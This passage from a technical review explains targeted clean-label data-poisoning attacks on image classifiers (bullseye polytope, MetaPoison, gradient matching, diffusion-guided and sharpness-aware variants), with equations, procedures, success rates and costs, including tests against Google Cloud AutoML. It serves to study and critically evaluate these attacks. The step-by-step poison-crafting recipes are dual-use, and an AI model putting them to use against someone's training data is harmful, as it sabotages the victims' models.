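To check whether centering mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues compared equal weights with nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Sets closer to equal generally did better, especially against black-box victims, so the improvement did not come from fixing the weights in advance alone. With convex polytope, the weights on the five poisons were on average about as uneven as if three poisons had equal weight and the other two had none.

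Having the target deep inside the polytope is only a partial explanation, since a five-poison polytope is so thin. Averaging may also help. Suppose each poison's features in the victim's network miss their intended position by an independent random error of the same typical size. The error in the weighted average is about 71% of that size when two poisons share the weight equally, and about 45% when five do. Real errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the benefit.

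Fixed weights make it harder for the attack to converge when dropout is on, because the features change randomly from round to round and the attack can no longer adjust the weights to compensate. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by averaging the features over three or five random draws of dropout in every round.

### Success rates against convex polytope

Aghakhani and colleagues reused Zhu and colleagues' networks, images and bound, again with five poisons among 500 images. With frozen extractors, the three-draw version of bullseye polytope beat convex polytope by 7.4 percentage points and the five-draw version by 8.4. These figures are averages over all 4,000 rounds, so they reflect each attack's speed as well as its final result. When both attacks stopped after 800 rounds, the basic bullseye attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases and convex polytope in 37.25%. The advantage nearly disappeared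 when the surrogates and the victim shared no training images.

The gap was wider with end-to-end fine-tuning. The basic version of bullseye polytope beat convex polytope by 18.25 percentage points, and the three-draw version beat it by 26.75. With 50 targets and eight victim models, those margins are 73 and 107 more successes out of 400. Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet. Limited time and computing resources kept both attacks to 1,500 rounds, which probably put convex polytope at a disadvantage because it converges more slowly.

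Most of these tests used frogs as targets and ships as the poison class. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried all 90 pairings of target and poison class in CIFAR-10 with frozen extractors, using five targets per pair, and had much less success when the poison class was airplane or deer. Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same ten classes. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which pretrained on different data, both attacks had far lower success rates on unfamiliar networks.

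### Computing time

Convex polytope took 17 hours to make five poisons against 18 surrogates, and about 15 of those hours were spent finding the weights. Bullseye polytope skips that step. For 4,000 rounds on frozen extractors, Aghakhani and colleagues report 1,002 minutes for convex polytope, 47 for the basic bullseye attack, 88 with three draws and 141 with five. For 1,500 rounds of the end-to-end attack, they report 1,180 minutes for convex polytope and 98 for bullseye polytope with three draws. They report 15 minutes for the basic end-to-end bullseye attack, which is inconsistent with their statement that convex polytope is 36 times slower, since that implies about 33 minutes.

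Part of the difference may come from the code. Aghakhani and colleagues thought the weight search could run faster, for instance by checking the loss less often, but left it unchanged to avoid weakening the older attack.

In their 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues report about 100 seconds per bullseye attack and 40 seconds per feature-collision attack on a single Nvidia 4090 graphics card, compared with more than an hour for convex polytope. They left convex polytope out of their experiments because they needed thousands of attacks. Spending 17 hours on a graphics card is not much of an obstacle for an attacker with one target, but the faster bullseye attack makes it practical for researchers to test many targets. Bullseye polytope is still in use. The experiments in *SAGE* (2026), on cleaning poisoned training data, include it with 500 poisons per attack on CIFAR-10.

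### More poisons or larger changes

Because the attack is fast, Aghakhani and colleagues could also test different numbers of poisons. With frozen extractors, bullseye polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisons (1% of the 500 images), 57.75% with ten (2%) and 75% with 25 (5%). Convex polytope's success rate rose from 37.25% with five poisons to 51.25% with ten, so an attacker using it could make up for its lower success rate by altering a few more images.

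Larger pixel changes helped much less. Raising the bound beyond 0.05 (about 13 out of 255) had a negligible effect on bullseye polytope with five poisons. At 0.03 (about 8 out of 255), the attack still succeeded 33% of the time, with much less visible distortion. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the attack fails when the fine-tuning set contains clean images of the target's own class very close to the target in the victim's feature space. Larger changes to the poisons do not remove those clean images.

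Extra poisons also helped against a filter that discards a training image when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbors in feature space. Using eight neighbors, the filter cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 42.5% to 1.25% with five poisons, but only from 57.75% to 31.25% with ten. In both cases it discarded about 26 or 27 of the 500 images, more than 20 of them clean.

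## MetaPoison: poisoning a network trained from scratch

Feature collision and the two polytope attacks need an existing feature extractor that the victim will leave mostly unchanged. A victim who trains from scratch has no such extractor, and a surrogate's features poorly predict those the victim's network will learn. The network's early layers would also train on the poisons from the start, so they could develop in a way that makes the faint patterns harmless.

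Huang and colleagues designed their attack around the training process instead. A network takes gradient steps on the poisons whatever its weights are, and the attacker can calculate how changing a pixel would alter those steps. Their attack, MetaPoison, returns to the two-level problem but replaces the full training run with two gradient steps, and it repeats this calculation on many networks at different stages of training. The name comes from meta-learning, which also differentiates through training steps, usually to find networks that adapt quickly to new tasks.

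### Looking two steps ahead

Suppose a surrogate network has weights $\theta_0$ at some point in its training. The attacker copies it and takes two ordinary steps, with learning rate $\alpha$, on batches that contain the poisons $X_p$ among clean images:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, X_p), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1, X_p)$$

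The attacker then runs the target image through the network with weights $\theta_2$ and measures the attacker's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$, which is low when the network assigns the target to the poison class. Because $\theta_2$ depends on the poisons' pixels, the chain rule gives the slope of this loss with respect to each of those pixels, and the attacker adjusts them to reduce the loss.

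If the attacker looked only one step ahead, the slope would be

$$\nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = -\alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)^\top \, \nabla_{X_p} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, X_p)$$

This formula is close to Koh and Liang's influence function, with the learning rate in place of the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. It estimates the network's parameters after the next training step rather than at the end of training.

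Poisons made for one network at one moment would probably fail on another. The full procedure therefore uses 24 surrogates:

1. Train the surrogates from different random weights, stopping each at a different epoch.
2. Copy each surrogate, take two steps on batches that include poisons, and measure the attacker's loss on the target.
3. Average the 24 losses, pass the gradient back through the steps to the pixels, and change the pixels within the permitted limits.
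4. Train each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data, and restart any that has reached the final epoch from new random weights.
5. Return to step 2, for 60 rounds in all.

A batch has 125 images, so with a 1% budget it contains one or two poisons on average, and sometimes none. In each round, the attack goes through an epoch, stores the gradient for each poison when it comes up, and updates all the poisons at the end. Huang and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that training the surrogates on clean data worked better than training them on the poisons.

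MetaPoison needs several surrogates. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with only one were ineffective, and that success leveled off at around 24 surrogates. The evidence that restarting the surrogates helps is weaker. Success was 60% with restarts and 51% without, over 100 victim runs. If each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

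Looking one step ahead gave weaker poisons than looking two ahead, but anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked why more steps did not help, since they should approximate the true problem better. In the published paper, Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient, and that an exact calculation for one training run would overfit to that run.

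Two training steps alone have very little effect on the target. In a test with frog poisons and an airplane target, the attacker's loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4, but the network assigns the target to the poison class only when the loss is below 0. The same poisons did change the target's predicted class after full training, because their small effects accumulated. The calculated loss is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work. In this test, it stopped falling after about 25 rounds, while success against newly trained victims kept rising up to 200 rounds.

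Huang and colleagues also tracked the features in a successful attack with 50 poisons. As training went on, the target moved steadily from its own class to the poison class, while the poisons stayed on the side nearest the target's class and did not collide with the target. Huang and colleagues suggest that the poisons share so many features with the target that the network can't separate them. This resembles the explanation for why the feature collision attack with 50 watermarked frogs worked, but MetaPoison's optimization found the shared features without a watermark.

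### Success rates from scratch

The attacker can raise or lower any pixel value in a poisoned image by up to 8 out of 255, and can also recolor the image using a single rule that shifts all pixels of the same color in the same way. The color shift is limited to 0.04 in LUV color space, compared with 0.06 in the work that introduced the technique. The two changes add up, so a pixel value can change by more than 8 in total, which makes the attack somewhat more permissive than one with a plain bound of 8.

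Huang and colleagues trained VGG13, ResNet20 and a small six-layer network called ConvNetBN from scratch on CIFAR-10. They used dog poisons against bird targets and frog poisons against airplane targets. For each pair, they took the first ten test images of the target's class and trained six victims per target, so each result covers 60 victims.

With 500 poisons (1% of the training set), the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the class pair. The success rate fell most steeply between 500 and 50 poisons (0.1%). Huang and colleagues still call the attack viable with five poisons (0.01%), and even a single poisoned dog image occasionally worked on ResNet20. Some successes at the smallest budgets may be ordinary misclassifications, because ResNet20 reached only about 80% validation accuracy with or without poisons. Above 2,500 poisons (5%), the success rate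 unexpectedly dropped, perhaps because so many poisons overfitted to the surrogates. At 5,000 (10%), which is every image in the poison class, overall accuracy also fell slightly.

The smaller budgets in this experiment were subsets of one set of 5,000 poisons, so their results come from an attacker who optimized all 5,000. In a separate test on one bird, 500 poisons taken from a set of 5,000 worked better than a set of 500 made on its own. An attacker can therefore make more poisons than they expect to get into the training set and still succeed if only some do.

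The earlier version of the paper reported success rates above 50% with 3–10% of the training set poisoned. That attack used a bound of 16 and no color change, so the smaller budget in the final paper does not simply reflect an improvement in the same attack.

MetaPoison needed far fewer poisons when the network was fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch. In the fine-tuning setup of Shafahi and colleagues, it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons (0.05%). Against networks trained from scratch, twenty times as many poisons gave 40–90% success. The comparison is rough, because the attacker knew the fine-tuned network's starting weights and the poisons used against it had a 30% watermark instead of the color change.

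Huang and colleagues tried every class pairing in CIFAR-10, with five targets per pair and two victims per target, to check whether their two main pairs were unusually easy. The attack could succeed on every pair, and the two main pairs were about average. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. To save time, Huang and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of that, which is a whole class. The test is useful for comparing pairs but is weak evidence of how well the attack works at a 1% budget.

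### When the victim trains differently

In the main experiments, the attacker's surrogates had the same architecture and training settings as the victim. Huang and colleagues then changed the victim's settings one at a time, using poisoned dog images at a 1% budget, ten target birds and 30 victims per target. They made the poisons using ConvNetBN surrogates trained with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125, and no regularization or augmentation.

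When the victim used the same settings, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 gave success rates of 83%, 93% and 98%. Batch sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 256 gave 83%, 89%, 96% and 91%. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, made almost no difference: the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

Data augmentation had the largest effect, reducing success from 95% to 76%. Huang and colleagues were surprised that it didn't do more, since random crops and flips change an image much more than the poisoning does. One possible reason is that the poisons contain features of the target, such as a shape, that survive a crop or a flip, whereas a precise pattern of pixels might not. The test did not include stronger forms of augmentation.

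Huang and colleagues also made poisons on each architecture and tested them on all three:

| Surrogates | ConvNetBN victim | ResNet20 victim | VGG13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Matching the victim's architecture mattered less than choosing a good surrogate. Poisons made on either of the other networks worked better against VGG13 than poisons made on VGG13 itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network for each batch and may keep the poisons from overfitting. They recommend making poisons on the strongest architecture available, which here was ResNet20.

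These tests changed one thing at a time, but a real victim may differ from the surrogates in several ways at once. Geiping and colleagues later ran the MetaPoison code with random targets and classes, against victims trained with augmentation and weight decay. With a 1% budget and a bound of 16, the attack succeeded 35% of the time on a six-layer network and 42.5% on ResNet-18, with standard errors of 11 and 8 points. These figures may understate the attack's success rate, because Huang and colleagues had tuned it for a bound of 8 plus the color change. Geiping and colleagues found signs of overfitting when they raised the bound to 32.

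The surrogates in Huang and colleagues' tests also trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the victims. A reviewer of the paper called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the entire training set and asked how the attack would perform if the attacker knew only part of it. The robustness tests don't cover this case, since they vary how the victim trains but not which clean images it has.

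### The Google Cloud AutoML test

Google Cloud AutoML Vision was a commercial service that trained an image classifier on images a customer uploaded. The customer chose how long to train and how fast the model should run, but could not see the architecture or the training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisoned dog images they had made on ResNet20, then tested the trained models on the target birds. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten birds.

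The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time at budgets as low as 0.5%, or 250 images, with little effect on validation accuracy. If each budget had 20 models, that means at least four successes, and four out of 20 is a rate of 20% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The test shows that poisons can work on a system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but they worked much less often than on Huang and colleagues' own networks.

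A reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper suggested that a victim could defeat an attack with such a low success rate by training several models and letting them vote. Voting would help if every bird had about a 20% chance of being misclassified each time a model was trained, but not if the poisons nearly always worked on two of the birds and never on the rest. Two models per bird are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth.

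### Computing cost

MetaPoison is expensive because every round goes through the whole training set for each surrogate, including the clean images. Geiping and colleagues express the cost in epochs of ordinary training. They count three steps per round (two unrolled steps and one clean update), double this for the extra work of passing gradients back through the steps, and multiply by 60 rounds and 24 surrogates:

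$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

The MetaPoison paper adds 253 epochs to bring the surrogates to their different starting stages, for a total of 8,893 epochs. But the sum it gives for those stages, 0 + 1 + … + 23, is 276, which would make the total 8,916. The clean update also shouldn't need doubling, and counting it only once brings the total to about 7,500. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude.

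Huang and colleagues wrote that MetaPoison takes about as much computation as feature collision, leaving aside the training of the surrogates. They counted 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison for MetaPoison and 12,000 for feature collision. But a pass in feature collision processes only the poison, whereas MetaPoison also processes 99 clean images for every poison when 1% of the training set is poisoned. Its 5,760 passes per poison therefore amount to 5,760 epochs over the whole training set.

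On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues needed only about six hours on one graphics card to make 500 poisons, because the images and the network were small. ImageNet has more than 20 times as many images, and much larger ones. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a single MetaPoison attack on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet would take over 500 days on one of their graphics cards. An attacker with many cards and one valuable target might accept that, but measuring a success rate over ten targets would take more than 5,000 card-days.

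The poison budget would also be a problem on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes of equal size, each class makes up only 0.1% of the training set, so an attacker who wanted to poison 1% would have to use several classes. Huang and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that poisoning several classes can work. When they spread poisons evenly over all ten classes, using 10% of the training set, the target bird received the chosen wrong label in 40–50% of cases. Doing the same on ImageNet would still have required a way to make poisons with much less computation. Geiping and colleagues found one in gradient matching.

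## Gradient matching: a cheaper attack on training from scratch

If an attacker could add the target image, labeled as the poison class, to the training set, training on it would move the victim's weights in a direction that makes the poison class more likely for that image. Geiping and colleagues reasoned that correctly labeled images that push the weights in the same direction should teach the network the same wrong answer. Gradient matching searches for such images, and it can do so with one trained surrogate, whereas MetaPoison used 24.

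### Imitating the target's gradient

The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Write $g^t$ for the gradient that the mislabeled target would contribute, and $g_i$ for the gradient of poison $i$ with its correct label:

$$g^t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

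Ideally, the average of the $g_i$ would equal $g^t$ at every set of weights the victim passes through. Any step that lowered the loss on the poisons would then also lower the attacker's loss on the target. Gradients change size dramatically over a training run, so Geiping and colleagues gave up on matching the size and matched only the direction. The attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle g^t,\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i \big\rangle}{\|g^t\|\;\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i\big\|}$$

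The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network had only two weights and the target's gradient were (3, 4), which has length 5. One poison has the gradient (4, 0) and another has (0, 3). Their cosine similarities with the target's gradient are 12/20 = 0.6 and 12/15 = 0.8. Their sum, (4, 3), is closer in direction to the target's gradient than either is alone, with a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, so the loss $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.04. If both poison gradients shrank to a hundredth of their size, $\mathcal{B}$ would still be 0.04, but the squared distance between their sum and the target's gradient would grow from 2 to about 24.5.

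To a first approximation, a training step of length $\ell$ down the poisons' gradient lowers the attacker's loss by $\ell\,\|g^t\|$ times the cosine similarity. Gradient matching is therefore close to a one-step version of MetaPoison, but it leaves out the clean images and uses a single fixed set of weights.

The limit on pixel changes stops the attack from simply reproducing the target. Without it, a poison identical to the target would make $\mathcal{B}$ zero at any weights. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown, in work on privacy, that minimizing this kind of loss can reconstruct an image from its gradient.

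### Making the poisons

The attacker starts with a network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The procedure is then:

1. Choose $P$ training images from the poison class and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
2. Shift, crop and perhaps flip each poison at random, then compute $\mathcal{B}$ and its slope with respect to every pixel.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, and clip any change that exceeds the bound.
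4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 250 rounds.
5. Start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The gradient matching objective covers all the network's layers, whereas feature collision uses only the features that reach the last layer. To compute the objective, the attacker needs a trained network and the images they intend to alter, but not the rest of the victim's data.

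This is also why the attack needs little computation, but the estimate of about one epoch of training is somewhat low for the default settings on CIFAR-10. If every round uses all the poisons, 250 rounds with eight restarts and a 1% budget process as many images as 20 epochs, not counting the extra work of differentiating a gradient. That is still hundreds of times fewer than MetaPoison's roughly 8,900 epochs. Cutting the rounds to 50 saves more computation but reduces success on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 40%.

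### What the descent proposition proves

The attacker matches gradients at one set of weights, while the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues offer a proposition about what happens if the alignment holds there too. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacker's loss, $\mathcal{L}$ the victim's whole training loss, and $\gamma_k$ the angle between their gradients at step $k$. Suppose the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ changes no faster than some constant $S$ times the distance the weights move. A training step of size $\alpha_k$ then gives

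$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1}) \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k}) - \alpha_k \|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 S\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$$

The middle term is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction. The last term allows for the curve of the loss, which can cancel the benefit if the step is too long. The attacker's loss is sure to fall when

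$$\alpha_k S \;<\; \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}$$

(The published proposition inverts the ratio of gradient lengths, but the proof has it as written here.) So a victim who is only trying to fit the training data also lowers the attacker's loss, provided the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and the steps are short enough.

The proposition also states that if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some point on, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. This does not follow from the stated conditions, because the proof also needs the steps not to be too short. For example, suppose there is a single weight $\theta$, the training loss is $\theta^2/2$, and the attacker's loss has a slope close to 1 between 0 and 1. Training from $\theta = 1$ with small steps lowers both losses at every step, in perfect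 alignment, but it ends at $\theta = 0$, where the attacker's loss still has a slope close to 1. Even where the slope reaches zero, the loss may not be low. The mathematics shows why aligned training helps the attacker, but not whether it helps enough to change the target's label.

The largest assumption, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gradients align. The attacker's objective involves only the poisons' gradient, but the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, 99% of which may be clean. In the two-weight example, the poisons contribute (4, 3). If the clean images contributed (−6, −2), the total would be (−2, 1), whose cosine similarity with the target's gradient is about −0.18. The step would then move the model away from the attacker's goal, even though the poisons' own gradient still aligned with the target's.

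Measurements on ResNet-18 suggest that this doesn't usually happen. Geiping and colleagues recorded the average cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and each training batch's gradient in every epoch. Early in training, it was positive in both the clean and poisoned runs. It then turned negative in the clean run, as expected when a network learns the target's true class, but stayed positive in the poisoned run. Individual batches may differ from the average, and some contain no poisons.

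### Surviving crops and flips

A perturbation that works on an exact arrangement of pixels may fail after the victim crops or flips the image. The attacker therefore applies random transformations in step 2, so that over 250 rounds the perturbation has to work under many different ones. Each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted average of pixels in the original, so the attacker can calculate how changing the original pixels affects the transformed image.

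Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the training images with a perturbation bound of 16. They used ten random targets and trained eight victim models for each. When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, poisons made with one surrogate model had a 100% success rate. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used augmentation, and recovered to 91.25%, with a standard error of 6 points, when the attacker accounted for it. Unexpected augmentation reduced MetaPoison's success less, from 95% to 76%, but that test used a different network and a smaller bound.

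An ensemble of eight surrogates without augmentation reached 78.75%, with a standard error of 12 points. The published table lists this result under a victim that doesn't use augmentation. That is probably a misprint, because a single surrogate reached 100% against such a victim and, according to the caption, augmentation can substitute for the ensemble. If so, one surrogate with augmentation did at least as well as eight without it, using about an eighth of the training compute.

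Restarts require only one surrogate, but eight restarts take eight times as much optimization as a single run. Geiping and colleagues found that more restarts improved success both with one network and with larger ensembles. They used eight restarts and one surrogate for most of their experiments.

They also tried replacing cosine similarity with squared distance in the loss, which reduced success to 61%. Squared distance worked better than cosine similarity only on ResNets with less than a quarter of the usual width. A different loss for the target, which had helped MetaPoison, gave 77.5%, but the standard errors were 9 or 10 points, so its difference from the original result could be due to chance.

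### Results on CIFAR-10

Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18 with 500 poisons and a pixel-change bound of 16. To isolate the effect of the objective, Geiping and colleagues kept the rest of their procedure and swapped in the objectives of bullseye polytope and feature collision, which succeeded 3.75% and 1.25% of the time. On a six-layer network with a bound of 32, gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time, bullseye polytope 79% and feature collision 52.5%. Attacks designed for a fixed feature extractor can therefore work on a network trained from scratch if it is shallow and the pixel changes are large, but they rarely succeed on a deeper network.

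Raising the poison budget above 1% brought no clear improvement. Success on a single target was 90% with a 1% budget, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%, and these differences are within the margin of error. Results for budgets below 1% are more useful for judging how many poisons an attacker needs, and most of them come from later papers.

Gradient matching succeeds less often when it attacks several targets at once, even if the number of poisoned images grows in proportion. With 1% of the training set poisoned for each target, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% for four and 31% for six. The targets in each group were random images from the same class, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that such images have little in common for the poisons to exploit. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) supports this explanation. It found that gradient matching did 86% better on average when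 the targets came from one cluster of similar images than when they were selected randomly.

Xu and colleagues report that success varies substantially across samples, which none of these averages show. Success also depends on the perturbation bound. With a bound of 8 instead of 16, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Poisons made on ResNet-18 worked fairly well against MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones, but rarely worked against VGG11 until the attacker included VGG11 networks among the surrogates.

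### ImageNet with a public model

Because the attack needs only one trained network, Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet using public pretrained models as surrogates instead of training their own. They made each set of poisons in under four hours of GPU time, then trained victim models from random weights for 40 epochs with data augmentation, momentum and weight decay.

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set (about 640 images) with a bound of 8 succeeded against ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. This is the lowest budget for which the paper gives an exact rate. The rate comes from eight successes in ten cases, with only one victim model trained per target, so its standard error is about 13 percentage points. The ten cases were random pairings, such as an otter as a Labrador retriever and a burrito as a plunger, so the attack didn't depend on the two classes looking alike. The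 paper also reports successful attacks on larger and more compact architectures with a 0.1% budget, roughly the size of an entire ImageNet class. Poisons made on one architecture could work on others.

Geiping and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know all the training data. They deleted a random portion of the victim's training images, clean and poisoned alike. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the images deleted and in three of five with 70% deleted. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five and three of five runs, respectively. Five runs are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from 80%, but they show that the attack can still work when the attacker knows only part of the data and many poisons are lost. Deletion leaves the poisoned share roughly unchanged,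 so these results don't show that a smaller share would be enough.

The test on Google Cloud AutoML was much less successful. Geiping and colleagues uploaded about 950,000 ImageNet images, of which 0.1% were poisons made on ResNet-18 with a bound of 32. They trained five models with a single target, an otter. The poison class, "Labrador retriever", was the top guess in one model and among the top five guesses in all five. By the usual definition, that is a success rate of 20% on one target, with pixel changes up to four times as large as in the 80% result. An unpoisoned model would be unlikely to rank "Labrador retriever" so high for an otter every time, so the poisons clearly affected a system whose design the attackers didn't know, but the test doesn't show whether the attackers could reliably control its top guess.

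### Starting from generated images

Gradient matching perturbs whichever images of the poison class the attacker picks, but some images may be much better starting points than others. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues generated images to serve as starting points instead of choosing from existing ones.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the attacker estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates a loss on that estimate and adjusts the next step to reduce that loss. Souri and colleagues combined two losses. One makes the image look like the poison class to a classifier, and the other is a gradient-matching loss, weighted lightly so that it doesn't spoil the image. The images often share the target's colors but still show the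 poison class. The attacker then perturbs them in the usual way, keeps the ones with the lowest loss and substitutes them for ordinary images in the training set.

For the guidance, they score each image separately:

$$1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{\langle g^t, g_i\rangle}{\|g^t\|\,\|g_i\|}$$

In the two-weight example, this loss is 1 − (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.3, compared with 0.04 for the sum. It favors images whose gradients individually match the target's, which makes sense when the attacker plans to keep only a few of them. Souri and colleagues found that it also produced better-looking images.

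Their main tests used ResNet-18 victims and ten random pairs of target and poison class:

| Dataset | Poisons | Bound | Gradient matching | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 16 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 12 | 0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 16 | 20% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 8 | 10% | 50% |
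| ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 16 | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 16 | 20% | 80% |

Each row covers only ten pairs, so a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points and no single row is conclusive. But the generated images did better in every row, usually by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, 50 of them came within about 20 points of the success rate that 500 ordinary poisons achieved in Geiping and colleagues' tests. The advantage depends on fairly large pixel changes. At a bound of 8, the same number of poisons worked on only one in ten CIFAR-10 targets.

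Generated images also helped two older attacks. On a six-layer network with 200 poisons and a bound of 32, they raised the success rate of bullseye polytope from 20% to 60% and that of feature collision from 10% to 30%. So at least part of the gain comes from the choice of images, not the gradient-matching objective.

The perturbation bound has a different meaning here because it limits the distance between the final poison and the generated image, which can itself be any distance from an existing photograph. This might not matter to an attacker who posts new pictures on the web, but one who can only tamper with pictures already in a dataset could not use the method. The human labeling test supports the claim that the generated images are correctly labeled, although the annotators saw them before the final perturbation.

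The victim also closely matched the attacker's assumptions, with the same architecture and the same 40-epoch training schedule as in Geiping and colleagues' experiments. Against ResNet-34, a deeper network of the same family, 50 poisons succeeded 37.5% of the time instead of 70%. Against MobileNet-V2, even 100 poisons succeeded only 14% of the time, and ordinary gradient matching never succeeded. Souri and colleagues add that the attacker needs a diffusion model trained on all or much of the victim's dataset, and has to generate many more poisons than the attack uses. The attack therefore again requires some of the knowledge and computation that gradient matching had made unnecessary.

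### Preparing for a less favorable network

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, tried to help poisons survive retraining by making them against a slightly worse network than the surrogate. They replace the attacker's loss at weights $\theta$ with the highest value it takes nearby:

$$\max_{\|v\|\leq\rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta+v), \qquad \text{approximated by} \quad v = \rho\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|}$$

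The approximation moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that makes the target hardest to misclassify. The attacker calculates the target's gradient at the new weights and matches the poisons to it. The rest of gradient matching is unchanged. This adds very little computation because the surrogate's weights are fixed, so the attacker makes the adjustment only once.

He and colleagues trained their victims for 160 epochs, four times as long as Geiping and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a 1% budget and a bound of 16, ordinary gradient matching succeeded 73% of the time and the new version 80%. With a 0.2% budget, or 100 poisons, the rates were 63% and 71%. Halving the bound to 8 reduced the 100-poison rates to 27% and 31.5%. Each figure averages 50 trials of ten random cases, with reported standard errors of about 3 points, so these estimates are much more precise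 than those from ten targets.

In the same tests, cutting the budget from 1% to 0.2% lowered the success rate of ordinary gradient matching from 73% to 63% on CIFAR-10, but from 90% to 54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the rate fell from 63% to 37%. The new version's success rate fell less on CIFAR-100, where it still reached 75% with the smaller budget.

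The 73% success rate for ordinary gradient matching is well below the original 90%, and He and colleagues attribute the gap to longer training. When they compared training lengths directly, both versions of the attack succeeded less often after 160 epochs than after 40. They describe the decline as slight, so other differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. A success rate measured after 40 epochs may still overstate how often the attack would succeed against a developer who trains longer.

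They also tested victims that differed from the ResNet-18 surrogate:

| Victim | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% |

The vision transformer, an architecture quite unlike the others, was pretrained, so that row isn't a test of training from scratch. The new version's success rate was 5 to 7 points higher on every architecture, including the one the attacker expected. Moving from ResNet-18 to VGG11 lowered the success rate by about 30 points for the ordinary attack and about 32 for the new version. He and colleagues conclude that their version adapts better to unknown architectures, but it makes the poisons stronger without making them noticeably less sensitive to the victim's architecture.

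Using more surrogates helped about as much. With the sharpness-aware loss, going from one surrogate to eight raised the success rate from 80% to 87%, while the time to make the poisons grew from under three minutes to 26 minutes.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

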